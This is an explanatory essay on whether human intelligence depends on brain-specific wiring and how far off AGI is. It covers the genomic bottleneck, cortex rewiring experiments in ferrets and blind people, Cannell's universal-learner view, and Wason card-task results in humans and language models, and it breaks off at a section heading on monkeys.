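# Is human intelligence too specific to the brain to rebuild in machines, and how far off is AGI?

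## The two claims and what each would mean for AI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do, or learn to do, roughly all the cognitive work that people do. Researchers disagree about when it will exist, partly because they disagree about the human brain. Some think human intelligence is a particular arrangement of wiring that evolution shaped for specific tasks, and that machines will not reproduce it soon. Others think it comes from a fairly simple learning system that engineers can rebuild without copying the brain or fully understanding it.

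The neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued for a strong form of the first view in *A critique of pure learning* (2019). He wrote that what people want from AGI matches human abilities so tightly that "only a machine structured similarly to a brain can achieve it". He compared AI with aircraft. A plane flies faster, higher and further than a bird and carries far more, but it cannot dive into the water for a fish or swoop silently from a tree onto a mouse. Similarly, he argued, computers beat people at chess but cannot match them on the peculiar set of tasks that make up human intelligence.

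The writer Jacob Cannell defends the opposite view. He thinks the brain starts with machinery for learning, a system of rewards, a rough layout and a small stock of simple circuits, and learns every significant mental skill from there. If he is right, a machine with a comparable learning system and enough of the right experience should pick up the same skills.

### How specific, and how far off

Zador, the neuroscientist, gives no date for AGI and is not necessarily pessimistic about how soon it could arrive. He suggests that engineers who matched the intelligence of a mouse might be only a small step from human intelligence, because he sees no evidence that the human brain uses any fundamental principle that a mouse's brain lacks.

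Knowing how specific human intelligence is to its wiring does not settle how long it will take to match, or vice versa, without a further assumption about how engineers would go about it. They could reach a very particular design quickly if they found a way to copy it or if an automated search found it, while a simple learning method could stay undiscovered for a long time. Zador acknowledges that nature may have evolved a powerful method for learning from raw experience, better than any that engineers had found when he wrote.

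The two answers combine in at least four ways, and each combination has defenders.

Paul Allen, the co-founder of Microsoft, and his colleague Mark Greaves argued in 2011 that human intelligence is specific to the brain and that AGI is far off. They thought the brain was too intricate for science to work out quickly. AI Impacts, a forecasting project, summarizes their claim in *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* as a prediction that human-level AI will not arrive by 2045, which was 34 years away when they wrote and is 19 years away now.

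A second group thinks human intelligence is specialised but still expects machines to be able to surpass it. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including the deep-learning pioneer Yann LeCun, take this position in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026). They don't predict when machines might surpass human intelligence.

Cannell and the inventor Ray Kurzweil answer "simple" and "soon". Kurzweil forecast that by 2045 superhuman AI would set off runaway growth, an event he calls the Singularity. In *One Half an Argument*, on the website Edge, he described a brain that starts from a fairly compact program in the genome and whose connections organise themselves through experience.

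Steven Byrnes, who works on AI safety, wrote in *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety series just finished* that learning enough about the brain to build brain-like AGI is "dramatically easier" than understanding the brain in full. He thought researchers might well learn enough within a decade or two.

Knowing that human intelligence is "specialised" helps very little in predicting when machines will match it. Byrnes could accept nearly everything Allen and Greaves believed about the difficulty of neuroscience and still expect AGI early, because he does not think builders need all that neuroscience. LeCun and his colleagues agree with Zador that human intelligence is not general, but they recommend that AI stop using it as a model.

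### Neurons, connections and learning

A neuron is a cell that receives signals from other neurons and fires an electrical pulse when enough signals arrive together. The pulse travels to junctions called synapses, where it makes the next neurons more or less likely to fire. Synapses differ in strength, so the same pulse can affect one neuron strongly and another hardly at all. By Zador's figures, the human brain has about a hundred billion neurons with more than a thousand synapses each, or at least a hundred trillion connections.

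The neocortex, or cortex for short, is the folded outer sheet of the mammalian brain, and it handles much of perception, language and planning. Its basic organisation dates back about 100 million years, to the first placental mammals. Much of human intelligence seems to come from a larger and more elaborate version of it.

A connectome is a map of which neurons in a nervous system connect to which. The roundworm *C. elegans* has a small one, with 302 neurons and about 7,000 synapses, and the pattern is largely the same in every individual of an inbred strain. A bare map leaves out how strong each connection is. Zador uses "wiring" to mean the map and the strengths together, and both matter to the dispute over how specific human intelligence is.

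An artificial neural network is a computer program with many simple units, loosely modelled on neurons, and a number for the strength of each connection between them. It learns by changing these strengths. Suppose engineers want a network that recognises giraffes. They feed in a picture as a set of numbers, which pass through the connections from unit to unit until the network produces a label. If the label is "elephant", a training procedure works out how each connection contributed to the error and shifts its strength slightly in the direction that would have made the answer better. After a great many pictures, the strengths settle at values that give the right label, ideally even for giraffes that were not in the training set. Nobody has to write a rule about long necks, because everything the network has learned is stored in its connection strengths and the firing threshold of each unit.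 If every unit connects to every unit, a network of N units has N² connection strengths and N thresholds, or N + N² numbers in total. A network of a thousand units needs 1,001,000 numbers.

The giraffe case is supervised learning, in which the training data include the right answers. Unsupervised learning extracts whatever regularities it can find in unlabeled data. The closely related method of self-supervised learning hides part of the data and trains the network to predict it. Goldfeder and colleagues credit self-supervised learning with the rise of the GPT language models, which learn to predict text. Reinforcement learning adjusts the network according to rewards that follow its actions.

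Brains also learn by changing synapses, but neuroscientists use the word "learning" more narrowly than engineers do. Engineers use it for any adjustment to a network's numbers, while neuroscientists mean a lasting change in an animal's behaviour that comes from its own experience. That excludes the wiring of the retina, which grows by genetic rules. As Zador points out, a network that starts with random strengths therefore has to get from its training data both what an animal would learn in its lifetime and what evolution would have supplied before birth. A child needs far fewer labelled pictures than a network does to recognise a giraffe, but that alone does not show that the child has the better learning method, because evolution may have given the child a head start.

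### Many mechanisms or one learner

How much of the brain's ability is there from the start? Two theories give opposite answers.

Evolved modularity is the view that the mind consists of many specialised mechanisms, each shaped by natural selection to solve a particular problem. Its most influential defenders are the psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby. The universal learning hypothesis is the view that people learn most mental skills with one general learning system, repeated across the surface of the cortex.

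For example, defenders of both theories can accept that adults have a patch of cortex that responds specifically to faces. On the evolved modularity view, the patch develops with circuitry for faces because ancestors who could tell faces apart left more children. On the universal learning view, it begins as ordinary cortex and becomes a face area because of the signals that reach it and the usefulness of recognising people. Zador, whose view falls between the two, thinks innate circuits provide a scaffold for face recognition, which each person then uses to learn particular faces.

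The two theories differ in how much design work AGI would require, but neither includes a forecast of when it will arrive. If the mind is a large collection of special mechanisms, a machine needs many of them, and a missing one may leave a gap in what it can do. If the mind is one learner repeated many times, the builder has to get a single mechanism right and then provide experience. Many mechanisms would not necessarily take longer to build than one, because training can produce specialised circuits that no engineer designed, as it does in the giraffe network, and a single mechanism may be very hard to find.

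### What it would mean to match a person

Goldfeder and colleagues sort definitions of AGI in two ways. Some definitions require a system that can already do the tasks, and others require one that can learn to do them. Definitions also differ in which tasks they include, from anything at all, to anything people can do, to only the important part of human work. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues want a system with the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, while OpenAI wants systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A machine whose few remaining weaknesses were in unpaid tasks could meet OpenAI's definition but not the one from Hendrycks and colleagues.

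People arguing about the brain and AGI also switch between four targets, and a premise that is decisive for one can be irrelevant to another.

**Copying a brain** means recording its structure in enough detail that a computer can run it. It hardly matters how peculiar human intelligence is, since a faithful copy would include the peculiarities. Cannon (2011) argued in a blog reply to Allen, *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, that scanning lets people model and simulate systems they do not understand. Allen's objection to this route, as AI Impacts summarises it, is that a good scan shows the parts, but the modeller still needs to know how they behave before the model will run. The difficulty of copying therefore depends on how much a structural map leaves out. If it leaves out little, copying is mostly a matter of better scanners and bigger computers, but if it leaves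 out a lot, researchers would need to do more neuroscience first.

**Understanding a brain** means having a scientific account of how its circuits produce thought. Allen and Greaves argued that such an account gets harder to reach the deeper one goes, which they called the "complexity brake". The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) quotes them as saying that the closer researchers look at the brain, the more neural variation they find. This difficulty delays AGI only if nobody can build a mind without first understanding one. Allen did not rest his whole case on that premise. He recognised two other ways to get the software, duplicating a brain and creating an equivalent from scratch, and his conclusion requires that none of the three succeeds by 2045.

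**Reproducing human behaviour** means building a machine that can do everything people can do. This is Zador's goal, and the specificity of the brain matters most here. The premise is that human abilities form such a particular set that only a brain-like design will cover it. To judge that, we need to know how much evolution supplies before learning starts, how hard it was for evolution to get from other animals to people, and whether human intelligence is general or only feels general to us.

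It also matters whether the behaviour includes using a body. In 2019, Zador listed building a nest, stalking prey and loading a dishwasher among the things no machine could do. None of these is cognitive work in the usual sense. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, defines AGI as a system that can do pretty much any cognitive task that people can. Goldfeder and colleagues object that this seems to leave out physical tasks such as walking. A machine could count as AGI by Hassabis's definition, and by the one at the head of this section, without being able to load a dishwasher.

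**Matching human usefulness** means building machines whose work is worth as much as a person's, however they do it. Airlines, similarly, don't need planes that can do everything a bird can. OpenAI's definition of AGI sets this kind of target. Goldfeder and colleagues go further and would give up on a single all-round machine, using one AI to fold proteins and another to fold laundry. This approach depends on dividing valuable work into tasks that a machine unlike a brain can do. Some jobs may be hard to divide because they require judgement, physical skill and knowledge of other people all at once. Neuroscience can suggest where machines will struggle, but testing existing machines on the work itself gives better evidence.

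## How much of the brain's design the genome can hold

Any wiring that evolution has shaped must pass from parent to child, mainly through the genome, an organism's full set of DNA. DNA is a chain of small molecules called nucleotides, and its length limits how much information it can store. Zador concludes from this limit that the genome must hold compact rules for wiring a brain, since a list of connections would not fit. Kurzweil concludes from the same limit that the brain's design is small enough for engineers to manage.

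### Counting the bits

A bit records the answer to one yes-or-no question. Each nucleotide is one of four kinds, so recording which kind it is takes 2 bits. The human genome has about 3 × 10⁹ nucleotides, so it can hold at most about 6 × 10⁹ bits, or 750 million bytes. Zador rounds this up to a gigabyte, about as much data as an hour of streaming video.

A list of the brain's connections would have to give the target of each one. With 10¹¹ neurons to choose from, naming a target takes log₂(10¹¹) bits, or about 37, because 37 yes-or-no answers are enough to pick out one item from a list of that length. The brain has about 10¹⁴ connections, so the whole list needs 10¹⁴ × 37 = 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits. Comparing that with the genome's capacity gives

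(3.7 × 10¹⁵) ÷ (6 × 10⁹) ≈ 6 × 10⁵.

The list is about 600,000 times too long, even if DNA did nothing except wire the brain. Zador describes the gap as "at least six orders of magnitude", or a factor of a million, which is slightly more than his own figures give. *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024), which Zador co-wrote, gives five to six orders of magnitude for the cortex alone. Zador calls this mismatch the genomic bottleneck.

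The worm *C. elegans*, by contrast, has a genome large enough to specify every connection between its neurons. The genome has about 10⁸ nucleotides and can hold 2 × 10⁸ bits. A table with one bit for every possible connection among the worm's 302 neurons needs 302², or about 91,000 bits, so the genome could hold about two thousand copies of it. The table would still fit easily with a few extra bits for the strength of each connection.

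The figure of 37 bits per connection assumes wiring with no pattern. Regular wiring takes far less. Zador's simplest example is a grid, where one rule, "connect to your four nearest neighbours", covers any number of neurons. But restricting each neuron to its nearest 100,000 neighbours would not save enough. Specifying each target would still take 17 bits, and the full list would be about 280,000 times too long for the genome. So evolution cannot have selected the vast majority of the human brain's connections one at a time. They must follow rules that they share with many others, depend on chance, or come from experience.

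### Kurzweil's million lines of code

In 2010 Kurzweil used the size of the genome to estimate how much software a brain would need. He started from the same 6 billion bits, which he gave as about 800 million bytes. Much of human DNA is repetitive. One sequence, Alu, occurs hundreds of thousands of times, and a compression program can store it once and note where it recurs. Kurzweil estimated that lossless compression would leave about 50 million bytes. He assigned half of that to the brain and equated those 25 million bytes with a million lines of code. Gizmodo's *Reverse Engineering of Human Brain Likely by 2020* reported that Terry Sejnowski, a computational neurobiologist at the Salk Institute, agreed that a million lines might be enough to simulate the brain.

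Kurzweil was right to allow for repetition, because the length of a genome is a poor guide to the complexity of the organism. The marbled lungfish, for example, has a genome more than 40 times as long as ours.

In *Ray Kurzweil Does Not Understand the Brain*, the biologist PZ Myers rejected the premise that the genome contains the brain's design. He described the genome as a collection of molecular tools, with conditional logic that makes cells respond to their surroundings. The brain forms as a few hundred billion cells interact, and what each cell does depends on its history and its neighbours. "The genome is not the program; it's the data," he wrote. He argued that Kurzweil would have to simulate all of development to get from that data to a brain.

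Myers cited RHEB, a protein of 184 amino acids that he reckoned would take up about 12 bytes in Kurzweil's estimate. RHEB activates one group of proteins involved in cell growth and inhibits another. Biologists discovered this by experiment, since nobody could calculate it from the sequence. Myers predicted that in 2020 computers would still be unable to produce a complete description of an unknown protein's functions from its sequence. He was right, although by the end of that year DeepMind's AlphaFold could predict the folded shapes of many proteins, which Myers had called an essential first step.

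Kurzweil answered that he had never proposed to work out the brain from its DNA. He expected researchers to learn its principles by studying brains, and by about 2030, not 2020. He had brought up the genome to rebut people who thought a comparable system would need trillions of lines of code. He claimed that the genome limits how much information the brain contains before it interacts with its environment. He added that the brain's structure is highly repetitive: the cerebellum, which helps with skills such as catching a ball, repeats a module of four types of neuron about ten billion times, and the cortex repeats a more complicated module about a billion times.

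The neurologist Steven Novella (2010), in *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity*, thought Myers was too harsh but agreed more with him than with Kurzweil. He objected that no brain exists before it interacts with an environment. The visual cortex, for example, needs visual input to develop, and the language areas need exposure to language. He also argued that a builder could not describe one module of cortex and then write "repeat a billion times", because each copy connects differently to the rest of the brain and the body.

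Novella's objection about the modules seems to me the stronger of the two.

Biologists blocked all neural activity in fish during development, in an experiment cited by Lachi, Huang and colleagues in *Stochastic Wiring of Cell Types Enhances Fitness by Generating Phenotypic Variability*. The fish could swim and respond to what they saw as soon as the activity returned, so at least some working circuits form without sensory input. The human cortex may well depend more on experience than a young fish's brain does.

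Myers replied in *Kurzweil still doesn't understand the brain* that the information in a seed puts no upper limit on a process that keeps adding information. By analogy, he argued, one can't work out how complicated Microsoft Word is by counting the transistors in an Intel chip, and a perfect copy of the chip would not come with any games.

Myers is right about the process as a whole. A full description of an adult brain would have to cover the genome, the cells and physics that turn it into tissue, chance events during growth, and everything the person has experienced. Kurzweil's 25 million bytes cover only the genome's share. But the chip analogy weakens Kurzweil's argument less than Myers supposed, because Kurzweil had already set aside what people learn. Programmers supply a chip's games, but nobody installs software in a newborn, so any ability that is neither learned nor a product of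 chance has to come from the genome and the cells that read it.

The argument is weakest where it converts bytes of DNA into lines of code. DNA is short partly because it relies so heavily on cells and physics. A protein chain folds without instructions for folding, but a programmer simulating this would have to write code for the physics. The code could also be shorter than the DNA, since a machine doesn't need the genes that keep cells alive. We can't tell from the genome's size whether the code would be longer or shorter.

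### Development as decompression

In *The Genomic Code*, Mitchell and Cheney (2024) compare the genome to a generative model, a compressed description together with a means of expanding it into new examples. They use this comparison to explain how a genome can contain information about an animal's form without being a blueprint of it. No stretch of DNA matches a particular part of the brain the way part of a blueprint matches part of a building.

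Their main comparison is with an autoencoder, a neural network with a narrow layer in the middle. Engineers might train one on pictures of horses. The first half, the encoder, compresses each picture into the few numbers that the middle layer can hold, and the second half, the decoder, learns to rebuild the picture from them. Because the middle layer holds so little, training pushes the network to store what horses have in common. Changing the middle numbers then produces pictures of new horses. In the analogy, evolution is the encoder, the genome is the compressed middle layer, and development is the decoder.

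Each of the middle numbers need not stand for a single feature, such as legs or a mane, and genes behave similarly. Most traits depend on many genetic variants with tiny effects, and most variants affect several traits. DNA encodes proteins and other molecules, and its other effects depend on how strongly those molecules bind to it and to each other. This binding determines which genes are active in each cell, and so whether the cell becomes, say, a neuron or a muscle cell. Chance also affects development, which is why genetically identical animals differ even in nearly identical surroundings.

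Mitchell and Cheney compare the genome to an autoencoder but do not claim that it literally is one. An embryo has to build its own decoder as it grows, because each new type of cell reads the DNA differently. The process begins with proteins already in the egg, but the mother's genome directed their production, so the egg is not a large independent source of design information. The genome also does not have to encode the physics and chemistry it relies on. Mitchell and Cheney point out that anyone who evolves artificial genomes in a computer has to provide a virtual physics for them to work in.

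On this account, Kurzweil can treat the genome as a compact store of information about the brain, but Myers is still right that nobody can read the brain's design directly from it.

### Squeezing a network through a small genome

Shuvaev and colleagues tested whether a small artificial genome could produce a network that works from the start. They used a large neural network to do a task and a much smaller one to stand in for the genome. Each neuron in the large network had a binary label. The small network took the labels of two neurons as input and produced the strength of the connection between them. Repeating this for every pair set all the connections in the large network. The labels loosely imitate the molecular tags on real neurons, which growing nerve fibres use to find their targets.

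For the image tasks, the researchers trained the large network for a while, then trained the small one to reproduce the resulting connection strengths. They started the large network's next round of training from the small network's approximation, and repeated the cycle 500 times. They then measured what they call innate performance, which is how well the large network did with strengths taken straight from the small one, before any further training.

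The large network for recognising handwritten digits had 636,010 adjustable numbers, and the small network that generated it had as few as 613. The large network for recognising ten kinds of object in colour photographs, such as cats and aeroplanes, had about 1.4 million. Random guessing is right 10% of the time on either task.

| Task | Compression | Correct before further training | Ordinary network after full training |
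|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 470-fold | 91% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| Colour photographs | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |
| Colour photographs | 146-fold | 72% | 89% |
| Colour photographs | 361-fold | 56% | 89% |

When the researchers shuffled the connection strengths that the small network had generated for the digit network, the digit network's accuracy fell to chance. So the small network had captured which connections should be strong and which weak, not just a good mix of the two.

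The researchers had hoped that compression would also pick out features useful for other tasks, but it did not help the digit network learn to recognise clothing. That network learned slightly more slowly than one starting from random connection strengths, as if it first had to unlearn the digits. The researchers suspected that both tasks were too simple to require general features of images.

The photograph network did better when it was transferred to pictures of house numbers. Starting from the compressed version worked as well as copying every connection strength, with 92 times fewer numbers to pass on, and cut training from about 20 passes through the data to one. With only the first layer transferred, the compressed version reached 50% correct in 3.2 passes, against 4.8 for a direct copy. Transferring only the last two layers made learning slower than starting from scratch. The early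 layers seem to hold features that many kinds of picture share, and the last layers features specific to the original task.

The method also worked for reinforcement learning. A network that played the video game BeamRider kept nearly all its skill at 492-fold compression and still played very well at about 3,500-fold. The researchers also achieved 4.9-fold compression of a network of only 6,092 numbers that controlled a simulated cheetah, which had to run as fast as possible. Uncompressed networks often learned to tumble along or slide on their backs, while the compressed ones ran normally from the first attempt. When they raised gravity by 50%, the compressed networks also started badly but recovered much faster than the uncompressed ones.

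These experiments show that a short description can produce a network that already works, but the highest compression they achieved, 3,500-fold, is about 170 times less than the 600,000-fold the brain would need. The method may scale, because the labels get longer only slowly as the number of neurons grows. Ten binary digits can distinguish 1,024 neurons, and 37 can distinguish more than 10¹¹. A small genome could therefore generate a network the size of a brain, but nobody has shown that such a network would do anything as complicated as a brain does.

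Random wiring could account for part of the gap between what the genome can hold and what the connectome contains. Lachi and colleagues sorted neurons into types and let the artificial genome set only the average and spread of connection strengths between each pair of types. They then drew each connection at random. On digits and photographs, this did worse than the exact method at low compression and better at high compression. If brains work similarly, many of the connectome's 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits describe details that don't need to be exact, and the part that matters is much smaller.

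### Short descriptions that are hard to find

If Kurzweil is right that 25 million bytes are enough for the brain's starting design, that limits how complex the design is, but it doesn't show how long engineers will need to find it. Zador gives an example of a wiring rule that fits in a sentence: given the rules of Go, find the network that plays it as well as possible. Nearly all the work is in carrying out the rule.

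The length of a 25-million-byte file doesn't measure how hard it would be to find a working design. Neither does the number of possible files of that length, 2 to the power of 200 million, because engineers would not search them blindly and more than one design would presumably work.

To find their small networks, Shuvaev and colleagues had to train the large one repeatedly and copy what it learned back into the artificial genome, rather than search for small networks directly. They acknowledge that real evolution cannot do this, since animals do not write what they learn into their DNA. Evolution had to rely on trial and error over hundreds of millions of years, with what Zador calls "countless quadrillions" of individuals. Engineers have faster methods, so the time evolution took cannot be used to predict how long they will take.

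We also can't infer from a short starting design how much experience a machine would need. In the photograph experiment, compression gave the network a head start but did not make it learn faster afterwards. Kurzweil's byte count covers only the initial design, and in his account on Edge the rest comes from experience. Forecasters who use the genome's size to estimate the computation needed to train AGI must therefore make a separate assumption about how much experience the machine needs.

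The bottleneck also doesn't settle whether the mind is many mechanisms or one learner. The small network that scored 94% on digits had 1,973 numbers, which take up about 8,000 bytes at four bytes each. Kurzweil's 25 million bytes could hold about 3,000 mechanisms of that size, or a single learning system like the one Cannell proposes, with most of the space left over.

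## Whether the cortex is one learning system or many specialised parts

Counting the genome's bytes can't show whether it builds many specialised mechanisms or one learning system. To find out, neuroscientists have changed the input the cortex receives as it grows and studied people whose cortex never received its usual input.

### One circuit, repeated

In 1978 the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle proposed that the whole neocortex repeats one basic circuit. In the 1950s he had pushed electrodes straight down through the cortex of cats and found that the neurons in a narrow vertical column responded to the same kind of touch on the same part of the body. Columns from different regions also have similar cells in similar layers. Mountcastle concluded that all columns carry out roughly the same operation, and that an area deals with sight or sound because of what it connects to.

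If he was right, evolution could enlarge the cortex by making more copies of a circuit it already had, which would take very little DNA. But circuits that look alike may do different things, because small differences in wiring can matter a great deal. A better test is to send an area signals it doesn't normally receive and see how it changes.

### Ferrets that see with their auditory cortex

Mriganka Sur and his colleagues rerouted signals from the eyes to the auditory cortex in newborn ferrets. Signals from the eyes and ears normally reach the cortex through the thalamus, a relay deep in the brain with a separate station for each sense. The researchers cut off the normal input to the auditory station, and nerve fibres from the eyes grew into it. They left the station's connections to the auditory cortex intact, so those connections now carried signals from the eyes instead of the ears.

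The auditory cortex normally contains a map of the cochlea, the organ of hearing, arranged by pitch. Roe, Pallas and colleagues found a map of the retina there instead, as they reported in *A map of visual space induced in primary auditory cortex*. The cochlea is in effect a single line of receptors and the retina is a sheet, so the map had two dimensions instead of one.

Many cells in the primary visual cortex, the first cortical area to receive signals from the eyes, respond best to edges at a particular angle. Neighbouring cells tend to prefer similar angles, and cells for all the different angles meet at points called pinwheel centres. Sharma, Angelucci and Sur (2000), in *Induction of visual orientation modules in auditory cortex*, looked for the same arrangement in four rewired ferrets. Cells in the auditory cortex were as sharply tuned to angle as cells in the visual cortex of normal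 ferrets. But the map of preferred angles was cruder, with 1.1 pinwheel centres per square millimetre compared with 4.5 in normal visual cortex, and its patches of similarly tuned cells were larger and less regular. The sideways connections within the auditory cortex had also become more like those in visual cortex, but did not fully match them.

Sur's group tested whether the ferrets saw with this cortex or experienced light as sound. Mind Hacks' *Lightning is always seen, thunder always heard* (2006) describes the experiment. The researchers rewired only one half of each ferret's brain, and the ferrets learned to go left when a light reached the normal half and right when they heard a sound. The researchers then showed a light to the rewired half. The ferrets should have gone right if they experienced it as a sound, but they went left.

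*Against cortical reorganisation* (Makin and Krakauer, 2023) reports that when the researchers destroyed the normal visual relay, it made little difference to how well the ferrets detected lights, but when they destroyed the rewired auditory cortex, the ferrets almost lost the ability. The ferrets could also use that cortex to tell wide stripes from narrow ones, though with less acuity than normal vision gives.

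Evolution can't have prepared the auditory cortex to detect edges, so at least this part of the visual cortex's function can come from its input. Makin and Krakauer accept the result but draw a narrower conclusion. An animal can detect a light or tell stripes apart by width without cells tuned to angles, so the ferrets' behaviour doesn't show that they used their new map of angles. The auditory and visual cortex also had similar circuits to begin with. Makin and Krakauer think it an open question whether the prefrontal cortex, an area at the front of the brain involved in planning, would have done as well with input from the eyes. Sur's group had itself suggested that the primary sensory areas perform similar operations whatever the sense, a more modest claim than Mountcastle's.

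Even in the thalamus, the new input did not change everything. According to *Connectivity-based structural and functional parcellation of the human cortex using diffusion imaging*, the fibres from the eyes clustered in the auditory part much as they do in the visual part, but the auditory part kept its normal arrangement of cells.

### Visual cortex in people born blind

In people born blind, the visual cortex is active during many non-visual tasks. *Functional reorganization of the visual cortex in blindness* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence, much of which suggests that areas keep their usual job but do it with a different sense. An area that responds to visible motion in sighted people responds to moving sounds and touches in blind people. Another area, which responds to seeing a face in sighted people, responds when a blind person feels one.

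Those findings can be reconciled with evolved modularity, since an area that evolved to track motion may be able to do so through whichever sense is available. Language and arithmetic are harder to explain this way, because evolution presumably did not prepare the visual cortex for either. Yet in people born blind, the visual cortex responds more to meaningful words than to meaningless ones, and more to sentences with complicated grammar. Those who show more of this activity also do better on tests of grammar. Other parts of the visual cortex respond to arithmetic, and respond more when the sums are harder.

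Saccone, Tian and Bedny (2024), in *Developing cortex is functionally pluripotent*, argue from evidence in blind people that a young area of cortex can develop any of several quite different functions. They propose that its long-range connections limit which functions it can develop. Visual cortex is connected to the networks for language and reasoning, and signals from those networks dominate when none come from the eyes. Brain scans of sighted newborns partly support this. In the visual areas beyond the primary one, activity rises and falls more closely with activity in the prefrontal cortex than in the areas for hearing and touch. Blind adults show the same pattern, but sighted adults show the opposite, so vision seems to establish the pattern found in sighted adults.

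The age at which a person loses a sense also matters. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Neuroplasticity* says that large-scale changes of this kind occur only in people who lacked a sense from birth. Xiao and colleagues find a less clear divide. Responses to speech and mathematics are stronger in people born blind than in people who lose their sight later, but the later group can also develop some specific new responses, such as to the identity of a voice.

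### Cannell's universal learner

*The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* (Cannell, 2015) combined the evidence from ferrets and blind people with the success of deep learning, the training of artificial neural networks with many layers. Cannell described the cortex as a set of general-purpose modules that become specialised as they learn. In his account, the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, learn to route information between the modules, so that the brain can assemble them into a procedure for a task such as reading or counting. His examples include blind people who navigate by the echoes of their own clicks, using "visual" cortex to process the echoes, and a device that gives blind people a crude form of vision through the tongue.

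Cannell argues from AI that many different learning algorithms, given suitable sensory data, develop the same features and connections that neuroscientists find in the cortex. He concludes that the data determine the structure. This evidence does show that nobody needs to build an edge detector by hand. But if many algorithms produce the same features, we can't infer from those features which algorithm the brain uses, or whether every region uses the same one.

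He also estimated that, measured by information, 99.999% of the adult mind is a product of culture. This estimate is weaker evidence in the dispute than it seems, because on any theory of the mind the genome could supply no more than 0.006% of the total, even if each of the brain's connections held only one bit. Cosmides and Tooby could accept the estimate too, but would add that the tiny inherited share determines what the rest becomes.

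A commenter under the post argued that Cannell had failed to explain two facts. The first is that particular functions sit in the same places in nearly everyone, and even in different species, whereas an artificial network trained twice from different random starting points usually divides the work among its units differently each time. The second is that damage to one place can take away one ability, such as recognising faces, often for good. The commenter thought a general learner should shift the job to another region.

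To explain why the cortex has a consistent layout, Cannell said that the primary visual cortex becomes visual because signals from the eyes arrive there, and that each later function develops where the connections are shortest. He compared brain damage to a computer hardware failure that also destroys the software. The brain can relearn the lost skill elsewhere, he said, but language takes about a decade to learn the first time, and adults have less spare cortex than children.

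Babies who have strokes around the time of birth are a fairly good test of that reply, because they have their whole childhood ahead of them. Most develop lifelong disabilities, according to Makin and Krakauer. Some do acquire normal language after damage to the left side of the brain, where language is usually stronger, and scans then show activity in the matching areas on the right. But those areas also take part in language in ordinary people, and children with damage on the right can have trouble with language too. So recovery seems to depend on circuits that were already suited to language. This evidence counts against Cannell less than it may seem to, because a large stroke also destroys long-range connections, which a general learner would need as much as a specialised one.

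Another commenter noted that the rewiring experiments only replaced one sense with another, and asked whether anyone had seen cortex take on a drastically different function. Cannell vaguely remembered something but couldn't name a case. The best candidate is the language activity in the visual cortex of people born blind.

### Cosmides and Tooby's argument, and the four cards

Cosmides and Tooby have described the mind as "a crowded zoo of evolved, domain-specific programs" (quoted by Cannell). *Origins of Domain Specificity* (1994) gives their theoretical reason for doubting that one general learner could replace these programs. A learner has to know what counts as success, which differs between choosing food, choosing a mate and helping a relative. Often an individual can't discover this from experience. For example, mating with a sibling makes unhealthy children more likely, but nobody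 could learn this by trial and error in time to benefit. Natural selection can respond to the pattern because it acts over many generations.

That is a good argument against a learner with no built-in goals, but Cannell's learner has an innate reward system. Evidence against his view would have to show that evolution had specialised the reasoning itself. Cosmides and Tooby looked for such evidence using a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in 1966.

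The puzzle uses four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. They show A, K, 4 and 7. The rule is that if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other. Which cards do you need to turn over to find out whether any breaks the rule?

Most people choose A, or A and 4. The right answer is A and 7, which typically about one person in ten gets. In 1982 the psychologists Richard Griggs and James Cox gave students in Florida the same problem in another form. Each card now stood for a person in a bar, with a drink on one side and an age on the other, and the rule was that anyone drinking beer must be over 19.

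| Letters and numbers | People in a bar | Turn it over? |
|---|---|---|
| A | Drinking beer | Yes. An odd number, or an age of 19 or under, would break the rule. |
| K | Drinking cola | No. The rule doesn't cover consonants or cola. |
| 4 | Aged 22 | No. Nothing on the other side could break the rule. |
| 7 | Aged 16 | Yes. A vowel, or a beer, would break the rule. |

The logic is identical, but about three-quarters of the students solved the drinking problem and none solved the abstract one.

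The students knew about drinking ages, so familiarity might explain the gap. Cosmides (1989), in *The Logic of Social Exchange*, therefore invented a tribe in which a man may eat cassava root only if he has a tattoo on his face. About three-quarters of her subjects solved this too, although none of them had come across such a rule before. Only about a fifth did when she presented an equally strange rule as a description of the tribe's habits, with no benefit that anyone had to earn. When she reversed some rules so that the logically correct cards would no longer expose a cheat, most people still chose the cards that would. Cosmides and Tooby concluded that people have an evolved mechanism for catching those who take a benefit without paying for it.

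Other psychologists found that people also score well on rules that involve no exchange, such as the safety rule of wearing gloves when cleaning up blood. In *Pragmatic Reasoning Schemas* (1985), Patricia Cheng and Keith Holyoak got good results from a permission rule with almost no content: to take action A, one must first satisfy precondition P. They thought people learn general patterns for permissions and obligations from ordinary life. Cosmides and Tooby replied that safety rules have an evolved mechanism of their own. In 2002 they and their colleagues described a patient with brain damage who solved 70% of the problems about safety but only 39% of those about social exchange. This suggests that the two kinds of reasoning are at least partly separate in adults. But the evidence comes from one patient, and the separation may have developed through learning.

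Language models can also be used to test the idea, because they have no evolutionary history of trading favours. In *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks*, Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2024) gave several models versions of Wason's problem. The models did better with realistic rules, such as one requiring skydivers to have parachutes, than with arbitrary rules about words on cards. A general learning procedure can therefore produce this kind of gap without natural selection.

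The experiment doesn't show what produced the gap in people. The models learned from text that people wrote, and may have picked up the effects of an evolved human mechanism from it. The skydiving rule is also about safety, so the experiment is a better test of whether content matters than of whether cheating is a special case. The models date from about 2022 and 2023, and a newer model that solved every version would show no gap. But the experiment does weaken the inference from "people reason better about social rules" to "evolution built a mechanism for social rules", an inference that was already doubtful after Cheng and Holyoak.

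### Monkeys that had never seen a face

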